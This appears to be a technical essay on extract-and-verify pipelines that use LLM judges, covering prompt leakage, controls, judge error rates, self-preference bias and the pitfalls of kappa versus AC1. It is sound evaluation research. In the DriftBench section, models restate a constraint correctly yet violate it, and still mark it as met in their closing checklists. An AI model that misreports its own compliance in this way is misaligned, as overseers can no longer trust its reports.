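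RLR3 hides the target from the extractor but still shows it the question, so the extractor can copy from the question. The test doesn't measure how often this happens. The results make such copying more plausible, because they suggest that an extractor sometimes uses a correct value from its prompt when the response doesn't give one. But the results come from a model trained specifically for this job. Before that training, the same model scored only 71.7% of criteria correctly, and an untrained judge might copy more or less often.

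Researchers who write the task prompt can sometimes keep the answer out of it. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of preferences and had a judge identify the algorithm that each response used to match people or assign objects. The judge could see the task prompt, but in this part of the study that prompt asked only for "a matching" or "an allocation" and named no algorithm or goal, so it contained no answer to copy. The researchers did list the possible algorithms in the judge prompt, but they also included the option that the response mentioned none, and told the judge to rely only on what the response explicitly mentioned or described.

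### Hiding the task prompt too

An extractor that sees only the source text can't copy conditions from the task prompt, so any prompt conditions it lists are ones the subject model restated. These still need to be subtracted from the count.

The main objection to withholding the prompt is that the extractor may not understand the text without it, as with the answer "In the Garden of Gethsemane". The workshop reasoning could include a sentence like "the second condition is easy, but the last one will be tight", and an extractor that hasn't seen the request would have to guess what this means or leave it out. Guessing is worse, because a wrong guess may look like a good item.

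This objection is strong for short answers but weaker for long reasoning, which often restates the task and so usually explains what "the last one" refers to.

A pipeline can also separate finding the items from interpreting them:

1. The extractor reads only the source text and lists the relevant passages. It leaves unclear references as they are and marks them.
2. A second call reads the task prompt and the finished list. It can explain a reference in square brackets, as Claimify does, but it can't add or remove items.
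3. A third call labels each item as given, derived or new.
4. A program checks that the number of items hasn't changed and that the words outside the brackets are still the same.

The list is complete before any model is given the task prompt, so the prompt can't add items to it. If the workshop reasoning never mentions lunch, the list won't include lunch, even if the prompt asks for a vegetarian one. The prompt can still affect how the second call interprets an item. The second call might explain "finish in good time" as "[by 17:00]" when the intended meaning was looser, but the brackets let a reader see and question that interpretation.

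The extra calls make this more expensive, and the first step can still miss a sentence whose importance is clear only from the request. An extractor might skip "Use the Lindenhof" as a passing remark if its prompt doesn't say that the task is to find a venue. A partial solution is to give the extractor a one-line description of the task, such as "the text plans an event", without any of the conditions. The description indicates what kind of item to look for and contains very little to copy. How well this works is an open question, but it would be easy to test by running the same extractor with the full prompt, the one-line description and no prompt, then comparing the three lists with one made by a person.

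### Requiring quotations

A pipeline can also require the extractor to support each item with an exact quotation from the source text. A program then rejects any item whose quotation isn't in that text. This stops the extractor from simply listing an example from the judge prompt or a condition that appears only in the task prompt.

The position of the quotation also shows which mention the extractor used. For example, 17:00 may appear in the reasoning once where the request is restated and again where the last session is scheduled. Language models can easily miscount characters, so it is better to have the model copy the words and let the program find them. If the words occur more than once, the extractor can copy a longer passage. VeryTrace uses a related check on its reasoning steps. Each step must include the ID numbers of the facts and steps it relies on, and a program confirms that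 those steps come before it.

A wrong item can still come with a genuine quotation from the text, and strict matching rejects some correct items that aren't exact copies. Keeping the quotation separate from the item reduces the second problem, because the item can then be a paraphrase while the quotation stays exact. But someone still has to check that the quotation supports the item. For example, an extractor that copies "lunch is vegetarian" from the request could attach the sentence "we break for lunch at 12:30". The program would find those words in the text and accept the item, even though they don't mention vegetarian food.

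Derived items, such as a budget per person, may need several quotations, because the text might give the budget, the number of people and the result of the division in different places. A sentence in the reasoning that states the result is enough on its own. Without one, the extractor probably did the division, and the model shouldn't get credit for it.

### A control with no source text

Whatever remedies a pipeline uses, researchers can easily check how much prompt content still gets through by running the extractor with an empty source text. The extractor still receives its usual judge prompt, including the task prompt if it normally sees that. It should return an empty list. Any claims it returns came from the prompts or from its general knowledge, because it received no text from the subject model. The test of activation descriptions used the same idea, and a model that received no activations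 answered just as well.

Unlike the first step of subtraction, which lists the items in the task prompt, the control requests the items in the source text without supplying one. Suppose the workshop extractor still returns a vegetarian lunch, a finish by 17:00 and a venue with wheelchair access. The first two are in the task prompt, so the extractor is copying from it. If wheelchair access is an example in the judge prompt, the extractor is copying from that as well.

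The control can show that the extractor tends to copy from the prompt, but not which items on a real list are wrong. The vegetarian lunch, for example, may be on the real list because the model's reasoning mentions it. An empty text is also an unusual input. The extractor may copy more than usual, or it may copy less because the text is so obviously empty. A more realistic control keeps the workshop request but uses a model's reasoning about an unrelated task, such as repairing a bicycle. The text then has a normal length and real content, and any workshop conditions on the list must have come from the prompt.

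Another useful check is to run the verifier on a list made from the task prompt alone. For the workshop, the plan satisfies all five items on that list, a satisfaction rate of 100%, compared with 78% for the list from the model's actual reasoning. A pipeline could therefore report a perfect score without reading any of the reasoning, so a high satisfaction rate is not evidence that the model carried its own ideas into the plan.

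## How well do judges decide whether an output satisfies a constraint?

Even if the extractor's workshop list is correct, the verifier still has to make nine decisions, some of them hard. To check "four small rooms for group work", for example, it may have to decide whether a foyer counts as a room.

### What a program should check

Judges can be bad at checks that are trivial for a program. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested verifiers on 820 pairs of writing instructions and outputs. Every instruction combined at least one constraint that code can check, such as a word count or a required keyword, with at least one about topic or tone. When GPT-4.1 judged each output in a single call, it passed 81% of the outputs that did not follow the instruction. It had particular trouble with word counts, which it tended to estimate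 instead of counting the words.

The researchers' own system, NSVIF, has a language model split the instruction into constraints and sort them into two kinds. For constraints that code can check, the model writes a short Python program. For the others it writes a short judge prompt. A logic solver then combines the verdicts. The researchers also tried a version in which a judge checked every constraint and only the last step used the solver:

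| Method, all with GPT-4.1 | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call for the whole instruction | 347 of 429 (81%) | 2 of 391 (0.5%) |
| A judge for each constraint | 81 of 429 (19%) | 49 of 391 (13%) |
| Programs where possible, a judge for the rest | 23 of 429 (5%) | 18 of 391 (5%) |

GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones probably count better, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the error rates. Splitting the instruction removed most false passes but caused more false failures, and the programs then reduced both.

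In all 23 of NSVIF's false passes, GPT-4.1 had changed the output while passing it to the program, and the changed text satisfied the instruction. A pipeline can avoid this by using ordinary code to pass the text. Small models also struggle to sort the constraints. GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong group for 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, to decide whether a text was about education, it might write a program that looked for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF did worse than a plain judge.

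### Results on RuVerBench

For constraints that need a judge, the most thorough test is probably RuVerBench, which Peng and colleagues published in June 2026. It has 2,458 cases, each with an output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output satisfies it. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens. In the other 843 it is the record of a coding agent's work, including its messages, tool calls and their results, averaging about 49,000 tokens.

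The criteria come from existing benchmarks, where people had written or checked them. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for "the most up-to-date information" with no date given. Hired annotators and an internal group then independently labelled every case. They agreed on 90.4% of cases, and the researchers rechecked the rest. The whole process took about 500 hours of skilled work.

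Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that always answered "yes", because the coding agents satisfied 83% of their criteria. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving satisfied and violated cases equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}).$$

Sensitivity is the share of satisfied cases that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of violated cases that it fails. A judge that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its average score is 50%, the same as a coin flip. RuVerBench calculates this score separately for four categories of criteria in each domain and averages the results. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which uses Claude 5.5 models as judges, reports the two rates separately, which is more informative because a single score doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

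These are the scores for some of the 18 models:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding-agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges come close to the human scores, but the comparison favors the humans because the final labels came from the same two groups of people being scored. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the final label, and a judge that got the case right lost points. The human figure for coding also averages two very different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group, and the best judge's score falls between them.

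Small models are much more usable for judging reports than coding records. Qwen3.5-9B is less than seven points behind the leader on reports but almost 18 behind on coding records, where the evidence for one criterion may be scattered over dozens of steps. Scores also vary by category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on criteria about a coding agent's planning and 72.1 on those about its tool use, so a judge's overall score can mislead someone who needs to check tool use.

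A judge that is more than 90% accurate on each item still gets at least one verdict wrong on many lists. If its accuracy is 94.7% and its errors are independent, it gets all nine workshop verdicts right 61% of the time. At 89.4% accuracy, this falls to 36%.

The models in RuVerBench date from spring 2026 or earlier. Some later results suggest that judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge agreed with human annotators 82.6% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed 79.3% of the time. But the annotators saw the judge's evidence before deciding, which could have pushed them toward its verdict. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three models with three experts on 4,052 criteria for financial reports. A model and an expert agreed 84.8% of the time on average,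 and two experts agreed 81.1% of the time.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) introduces a harder test, with 2,464 expert criteria for 24 banking tasks. The verifier has to inspect several files and the state of the agent's tools, not just text. A judge that does well on tests that use reports may do much worse on this one.

### Half-met conditions and added ones

Peng and colleagues examined the strongest judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. One is passing an output that only partly satisfies a criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that instead gave the market, the period and the main conclusion.

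The other mistake is adding requirements. One answer correctly described GitHub's filter for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, failed the answer because it did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, which the criterion did not require. A judge checking whether a workshop plan provides vegetarian food would make the same mistake if it failed a plan with a vegetarian buffet for not including a menu.

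A judge can also replace a criterion with its own idea of good behaviour. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a response in English because the user had written in English. Replying in the user's language is usually sensible, but the instruction overrode that practice. This error is especially relevant to extracted constraints, since a model's reasoning often sets unusual conditions that a judge might consider unnecessary.

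Some added requirements come from conditions that never applied. GPT-5.4 often marked coding agents as failing for skipping steps that were optional or whose conditions had not been met. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) handles this by marking some criteria as conditional when they are written. For example, if the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two criteria should count, depending on what the shop has. The paper also separates writing criteria from scoring, because a model that does both in one call writes criteria to fit what the agent did.

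Judges with similar scores make different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. Their strictness also varied with the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records but lenient on reports, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the opposite.

The low overlap is encouraging for using a second judge to catch the first one's errors, but it is higher than chance. If two judges each erred independently on 10% of cases, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the cases that either got wrong (assuming Peng and colleagues calculate overlap this way). So some cases are hard for every judge, and agreement between two judges doesn't guarantee that they are right. Disagreement is still a useful warning. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three models disagreed on 616 criteria, and the three experts also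 disagreed with one another on 60% of those.

### Stricter prompts

Telling lenient judges to be strict doesn't reliably help, and a prompt that helps one judge may not help another. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed a pass only if the output satisfied the criterion explicitly and completely. On coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On reports, it made four of the six models worse and barely helped the other two. Telling judges to accept equivalent wording also had mixed effects.

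These figures are rough because the researchers ran the comparison on a fifth of the benchmark. That fifth probably contains only about 29 coding cases with a violated constraint, and changing the verdict on one of them can move the score by roughly two points.

Examples in the judge prompt can affect strictness too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) had a judge grade the same answers to two sets of questions about videos while varying how many of the examples in its prompt ended in "yes". When most ended in "yes", the judge's acceptance rate exceeded people's by 29.5 percentage points on one set and 19.5 on the other. An equal skew toward "no" had no such effect. This asymmetry may not be general, because the study tested one judge and only one set of "no"-heavy examples per dataset, but balancing the examples is an easy precaution.

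Rewriting vague criteria can make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports this result for a panel of five judges, using criteria rewritten by Claude Opus 5.5. A clearer criterion may still differ from what the people who labelled the cases had in mind.

### Several items per call

Checking all nine workshop items in one call uses fewer tokens than nine separate calls, because the judge processes the plan only once. Whether this harms accuracy seems to depend on how long the output is and how scattered the evidence is.

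On RuVerBench's reports, putting two to four criteria in a call changed scores by between +2.3 and −6.5 points, with no clear pattern. The losses were much larger on coding records, where Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two criteria per call and GLM-5.1 lost 35 with five. GLM-5.1 scored about 81 on the full set of coding records, so a loss of 35 would leave it at about 46, worse than random guessing. Divided attention alone is unlikely to cause such a large drop. Small samples may have contributed. Badly formatted replies may have too, since the researchers gave random labels to replies that their software couldn't read.

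Other tests on shorter texts found much smaller effects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared one call per criterion with one call for the whole list on answers to chemistry questions. The difference ranged from −0.9 to +2.2 points across three judges, effectively a tie. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging the whole list in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to pass items, by an amount that depended on the item's position. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on instruction following, recommends separate calls with reasoning for reliability, though they cost more.

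For a one-page workshop plan and a strong judge, checking the whole list in a single call is probably fine. It would still be worth running the call again with the list shuffled, to see whether an item's position affects its verdict. For long agent records, separate calls for each item look worth the money.

### Repeated votes

Another option is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is right with probability $p$ and the calls are independent, the chance that the majority of an odd number $k$ of votes is right is

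$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

If a judge gives the correct verdict with probability $p = 0.8$, taking the majority of three independent votes raises that chance to 90%, and five votes raise it to 94%. With $p = 0.3$, three votes lower it to 22% and five lower it to 16%. Voting therefore helps on items where the judge is usually right and hurts where it is usually wrong.

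Peng and colleagues found that voting raised scores by up to 4.5 points on coding records and 1.2 on reports, with most of the improvement coming from the first three to five votes. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, whose score on coding records rose slightly with three votes but was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. On about a fifth of the criteria, most of its judgments were wrong, so voting consistently produced the wrong answer.

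Repeated votes help even less when the judge is stable. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini gave the same verdicts on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs. This consistency helps with reproducing a result, but a judge can repeat a wrong verdict as reliably as a right one. Because the strongest judges' errors overlap so little, a vote from a different model seems more useful than a fifth vote from the same one.

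### Testing a judge on answers written to pass or fail

Before using a verifier, people can test it on outputs whose correct verdicts they already know. Writing such outputs by hand is slow, so *SEQUOR* had other models write them. Its researchers paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it. The researchers inspected a sample to check that the answers did what they were supposed to. Four open-weight judges then gave their verdicts:

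| Judge | Correct on answers meant to satisfy | Correct on answers meant to violate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 87.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (instruct) | 84.9% | 98.1% |

At face value, these judges almost never miss a violation but wrongly fail about one in ten answers that satisfy the constraint. Such errors would greatly affect SEQUOR's own results, which rely on GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, because a response counts as successful only if it satisfies every active constraint. If the judge wrongly fails 11.7% of satisfied constraints, a perfect model with three constraints would be scored as successful only 69% of the time, assuming independent errors.

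The true error rate may be lower, because a model that tries to satisfy a constraint sometimes fails. If Gemini wrote 105 words when the limit was 100, a judge that failed the answer would be right, but the test would count the judge's decision as wrong. Violating a constraint on purpose is much easier, which could explain part of the difference between the two columns.

Another reason the 98% figures are probably too high is that a model told to break a rule tends to break it obviously, while real failures are often near misses, such as two small rooms instead of four. The constraints were also unusually clear-cut, because SEQUOR kept only those on which three judges mostly gave the same verdict. Those three judges are among the four in the table.

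Su and colleagues' method of making bad cases seems better suited to this. They started with an output that a person had confirmed satisfied its instruction, then changed the instruction so that the output violated it. The workshop plan ends at 16:45, so changing the limit from 17:00 to 16:30 creates a violation that is certain but not glaring. A tester could do the same with the price or the number of rooms. Each changed item tests whether the judge checks the exact condition or only recognises the topic.

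### The shuffled control

A shuffled control tests the verifier without requiring new outputs. The tester pairs each list of items with an output from a different example and runs the verifier again. If the verifier passes the mismatched pairs as often as the real ones, its verdicts don't show whether an output satisfies the items.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AURAL*, used this control on training data for a voice assistant. Each example contains a short piece of reasoning about a recording, ending in a plan for the reply, and then the reply itself. In one, a speaker announces a promotion in a heavy, reluctant voice. The plan is to acknowledge the weight of the news and then ask what makes it daunting, and the reply does both. A judge rated whether the reply carried out the plan, for 300 dialogues:

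| Pairing | Fully carried out | Partly | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan with its own reply | 91.3% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Plan with a reply from another example | 6.0% | 31.0% | 63.0% |

The gap rules out a judge that passes everything. It also shows that most plans were specific enough to exclude a random reply.

Testing the judge on replies from other dialogues shows much less about whether it can spot a reply that carries out only most of a plan. Those replies are usually about something else, so the judge could reject them by topic without checking any details. It would then do very well on this control even if it accepted every on-topic reply that left the plan unfinished.

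A judge that passes a mismatched reply may be correct when the item is generic, since a plan such as "acknowledge the feeling, then ask a question" fits many replies. That could explain some of the 6% and much of the 31%. The control can't distinguish a lenient judge from a vague item, so someone has to read the mismatched pairs that passed.

The control is also hard to interpret when every output answers the same prompt. Suppose several models plan the same workshop, and a tester pairs one model's reasoning with another's plan. Any competent plan meets the five stated conditions and the derived limit per person, so the mismatched pair scores at least six of nine items, or 67%, compared with 78% for the real pair. Even a perfect verifier would show only a small gap. The tester should therefore use only new items for this version of the control, though two models may still choose the same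 starting time by coincidence.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the plan shaped the reply or merely described it afterwards. Their control can't show which, because one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote each plan and reply together, and we would expect a close match either way. Testing whether the plan had an effect would require changing it and seeing whether the reply changed too.

### Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

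Some judges check the link between reasoning and answer without making a list first. Santano's scanner works through a fixed series of checks and labels each transcript with only the first problem it finds. It first checks whether the text contains any reasoning, and it sensibly doesn't count text that only restates the question. It then looks for contradictions, confusion, an answer that goes against the conclusion, considerations that the answer ignores, and reasoning too thin to have produced the answer.

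The choice of judge mattered a lot on the 60 test transcripts:

| Judge | Share of reported problems that were real | Share of real problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92% | 39% |

Even Opus 4.6 identified none of the five transcripts whose reasoning contradicted itself. DeepSeek's low figure may reflect format more than judgement, because the model often returned output that the software couldn't use.

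On transcripts from real safety evaluations, the scanner reported inconsistency in 0% to 26% of cases. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from, and the most common label was insufficient reasoning. But Gemini supplies only a summary of its reasoning, so the full reasoning may have been adequate, and the rate partly depends on how much text the provider shows.

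One of Santano's examples also looks like a judge adding a requirement. A user asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill organisms. The model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned that it should refuse, noted that it could add a neutral statement, settled on "a brief refusal", and gave one. The scanner labelled this as abandoned reasoning because the response lacked the neutral statement, which the model had only considered adding.

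Very high consistency rates are also hard to interpret. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write down their understanding of a maths problem, its facts and a plan before reasoning. A judge, QwQ-32B, then checked whether the reasoning followed each of these. For the smallest model on competition problems, the judge found that the reasoning followed the understanding 98% of the time, the facts 99% and the plan 94%.

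An earlier version of the same model, before reinforcement learning, scored 98%, 99% and 95%, even though it referred to its earlier sections far less often. It mentioned its understanding of the problem in 7% of cases, compared with 94% after training. Both versions may have followed their notes equally well while the trained one mentioned it more often, or the judge may pass nearly everything. The facts section also consists largely of conditions from the problem itself, which any sensible solution uses whether or not the model looks back at its notes.

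### One model family in both jobs

Many pipelines use the same model as extractor and verifier for convenience, but a model may score its own extractions too leniently. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) tested this with models from five families. Each model read research literature and extracted claims about how an intervention works and in what context. A verifier from each family then scored every model's extractions from 0 to 3, with cues about which model had written them.

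After adjusting for how generously each verifier scored overall, the researchers found that three of the five families preferred their own extractions by less than a verifier's scores varied when it scored the same work twice. For the other two, Claude and Codex, the result was borderline. Before the adjustment, four of the five families appeared to favour their own, but some verifiers gave higher scores than others overall, by up to 0.43 points. A verifier that gives every extraction an extra 0.4 points will score its own family's work higher than other verifiers do, even if it has no preference for that family.

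Evidence from other kinds of judging is mixed, and much of it concerns a slightly different risk, that the verifier favours the subject model whose output it scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges overrated Gemma models on health questions, by nearly 11 points in one case, while Llama judges showed no strong preference. The bias was relatively small on instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference for a model's own text, and cites a comparison of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own outputs and nine disfavoured them.

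Shared mistakes may be a bigger danger than favouritism. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. On average, they favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong, as one would expect if a model that misreads an image misreads it again when checking. Likewise, a model that takes "finish before evening" to mean 17:00 when extracting may well read it the same way when verifying.

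A verifier from another model family is therefore a sensible default, especially for items that need interpretation. But changing the verifier also changes how strict the scoring is, and in Søfteland and colleagues' experiment that mattered more than a verifier's bias toward its own family. Running both verifiers on the same outputs before switching would show the difference in strictness, which could otherwise look like a change in the subject model.

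## What do agreement measures say about a judge?

The simplest way to test a verifier is to have a person label the same items and count how often the two give the same verdict. If they agree on eight of the nine workshop items, their percentage agreement, also called raw agreement, is 89%. This measure is easy to understand, but it can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other.

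Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the extreme example of two people who search a text of about 19,000 words for the roughly 200 in passages about renaming a gene. If each marks 200 words with no overlap, they still agree on 98% of the text, because nearly all of it has nothing to do with renaming.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the chance agreement,

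$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Chance here means that each rater flags items at their usual rate but picks them at random. If one rater flags a share $a$ of the items and the other a share $b$, then

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. In the gene example it is just below zero. According to Artstein, computational linguists usually accept values above 0.8 as reliable, and sometimes accept slightly lower values.

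Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Its main difference from kappa is that some disagreements can count more than others. Suppose raters choose between satisfied, stretched and violated, coded as 0, 1 and 2, and each disagreement is weighted by the squared difference between the codes. A split between stretched and violated then has a weight of 1, and a split between satisfied and violated has a weight of 4. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing labels. For two raters and simple categories, its value is usually close to kappa.

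### Models that restate a constraint and break it

Extract-and-verify pipelines face the problem of rare categories because outputs often satisfy most of their constraints. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) gives an example. It introduces DriftBench, which tests whether models keep to a research brief while a user pushes them to improve their proposal.

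Each of the 38 briefs has an objective, five to eight hard constraints and a few "banned moves". Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions. In the pressure condition, the user asks for an idea, then over four turns asks for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, another component and a tighter causal story, and in the sixth turn asks for the final proposal. In another condition, the user writes only "Continue." in the middle turns, and in a third, the model writes its proposal in a single turn. The last condition is the pressure condition with two reminders of the brief added.

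After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asks the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to repeat the brief's objective, constraints and banned moves word for word. The main conversation never includes this exchange. The brief is still in the model's context, so the probe tests whether the model can reproduce the constraints on demand, not whether it has memorised them. Accuracy on the last probe averaged 97.3%. Most of the shortfall came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose replies hit a length limit. It scored 100% when Kruthof raised the limit.

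A judge then scored each final proposal from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal fully respects every hard constraint, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 means it clearly violates one. Kruthof calls a pressure run "knows-but-violates" if the model passed the last probe but its proposal scored below 4. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the rate of such runs ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The name is a bit strong, since 91% of these runs scored 3, which is short of a clear violation.

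In one run, the brief for a study of measles outbreaks excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal, kept that number to the end, and marked the constraint as met in its closing checklist, but in the last probe it correctly restated the limit as 10,000. Pressure can't have caused this error, because the model made it in the first turn. The judge gave the proposal a 3, although a limit off by a factor of ten looks more like a violation.

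Such checklists were almost useless for finding problems. Kruthof looked at constraints that a judge had marked as stretched or violated in proposals from five of the models. In 229 cases, the model's own final checklist included the constraint. The model marked it as met in 223 of those cases and never as unmet. A verifier that accepts a checklist as evidence would therefore pass nearly all of these constraints.

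Reminders of the brief helped some models. They lowered the knows-but-violates rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but Llama's rate barely moved.

### When 96% agreement gives a kappa of 0.16

Kruthof also wrote programs to check 104 of the 234 hard constraints, mostly numerical limits, and compared their results with a judge's verdicts on 2,981 items. The programs flagged 0.5% of the items, the judge marked 3.9% as stretched or violated, and the two agreed on 96.3%. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

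| | Program flagged the item | Program did not |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the item | 10 | 106 |
| Judge did not | 5 | 2,860 |

The chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.005 \times 0.039 + 0.995 \times 0.961 \approx 0.956,$$

which leaves a kappa of about 0.15. (Kruthof reports 0.16, from unrounded figures.)

The low kappa is a reason not to rely on the 96.3% agreement. Almost all of that agreement comes from items that neither the judge nor the programs flagged, so it provides almost no evidence that the judge can find violations. A judge that passed every item would have agreed with the programs more often, on 99.5% of the items, but its kappa would have been zero.

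But the low kappa doesn't show that the judge was wrong. The judge flagged about eight times as many items as the programs did, so kappa would have been only about 0.22 even if the judge had flagged all 15 of the programs' items. Some of the extra flags may be real problems that the programs missed. The standards differed too, since the judge could mark a constraint as stretched. Counting only outright violations raises agreement to 99.4% and kappa to 0.37.

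Percentage agreement and kappa were only weakly related across the different kinds of constraint. Limits on budgets had the lowest agreement, 89.6%, but the highest kappa, 0.61. Limits on duration had 98.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.11. Kruthof had told reviewers that the programs would calibrate the judge, but withdrew that claim.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) treats low kappa values despite high agreement as a defect of kappa. In one of its examples, two raters decide whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both answer yes for 118 people and they disagree about the other seven, so they agree 94.4% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero.

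Gwet argues that chance agreement arises only when a rater guesses, and that kappa assumes far too much of it when nearly everything falls into one category. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, keeps kappa's formula but changes the chance term to

$$p_e = 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the average share of items that the two raters flag. When flags are rare, this term is close to 0, while kappa's is close to 1. For Kruthof's figures, $p$ is 0.022, the chance agreement is 0.043 and AC1 is about 0.96.

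The same table therefore gives 0.16 or 0.96, depending on the coefficient. AC1 is reasonable for measuring how often two raters will give the same verdict, but it is nearly useless for measuring whether a judge finds violations, because a judge that passed everything would score 0.99 against the programs. In Gwet's own example, the raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait, so kappa's low value seems right if those are the cases that matter. The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also points out that the two scales can't be compared, so the usual labels for kappa values don't apply to AC1.

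When violations are rare, the four counts in the table are more informative than any coefficient, and they take up very little space.

### The judge against people

Kruthof also had people check 109 of the proposals in the final sample. Three raters labelled each constraint, and the middle of their three labels counted as the human verdict. This is how the judge's scores compare, counting a score of 2 or lower as a reported violation:

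| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scored 2 or lower | 5 | 2 |
| Judge scored 3 or 4 | 25 | 77 |

The judge caught only 5 of the 30 proposals with a violation, a sensitivity of 17%. It cleared 77 of the other 79, a specificity of 97%. Percentage agreement was 75%, barely better than the 72% a judge would get by never reporting a violation.

Kappa for this table is about 0.19, almost the same as for the comparison with the programs, even though the judge flagged far more than the programs did and far less than the people did. Kappa doesn't show which rater flagged more, so a reader couldn't detect this difference from the two coefficients alone.

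The judge may be a little better than the 17% suggests. It probably gave a 3 to some of the 25 proposals it missed, so it may have detected a problem but rated it minor. The judge also read each model's closing checklist, which Kruthof had removed from the version the people saw. That may partly explain its leniency, since the checklists nearly always listed no problems.

People and the judge agreed that pressure makes proposals worse, but the judge understated the effect. On the 67 checked proposals from the single-turn and pressure conditions, the average human score was 1.11 points lower under pressure, while the judge's average was 0.42 points lower.

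### What stays the same when the judge changes

Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored the same 1,057 proposals from the single-turn and pressure conditions. GPT-5.4 was stricter by 0.535 points on average:

| | Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, single turn | 3.77 | 3.24 |
| Average score, under pressure | 3.45 | 2.90 |
| Change | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Lowest knows-but-violates rate | GPT-5.4, 7.9% | GPT-5.4, 42.1% |
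| Highest knows-but-violates rate | Llama 3.3 70B, 93.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98.7% |

The effect of pressure was nearly the same under both judges, because subtracting one condition's average from the other's cancels out any strictness a judge applies equally to both. For individual models, the two judges' estimates of this effect differed by at most 0.18 points. GPT-5.4 also had the lowest rate under both judges, so its first place doesn't depend on judging itself.

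The knows-but-violates rates changed greatly because they depend on whether a proposal scores below 4. About 85% of the pressure scores were a 3 or a 4, so a judge that is half a point stricter moves many proposals across that cutoff. The worst model also changed, but four models were so close under GPT-5.4 that their order means little.

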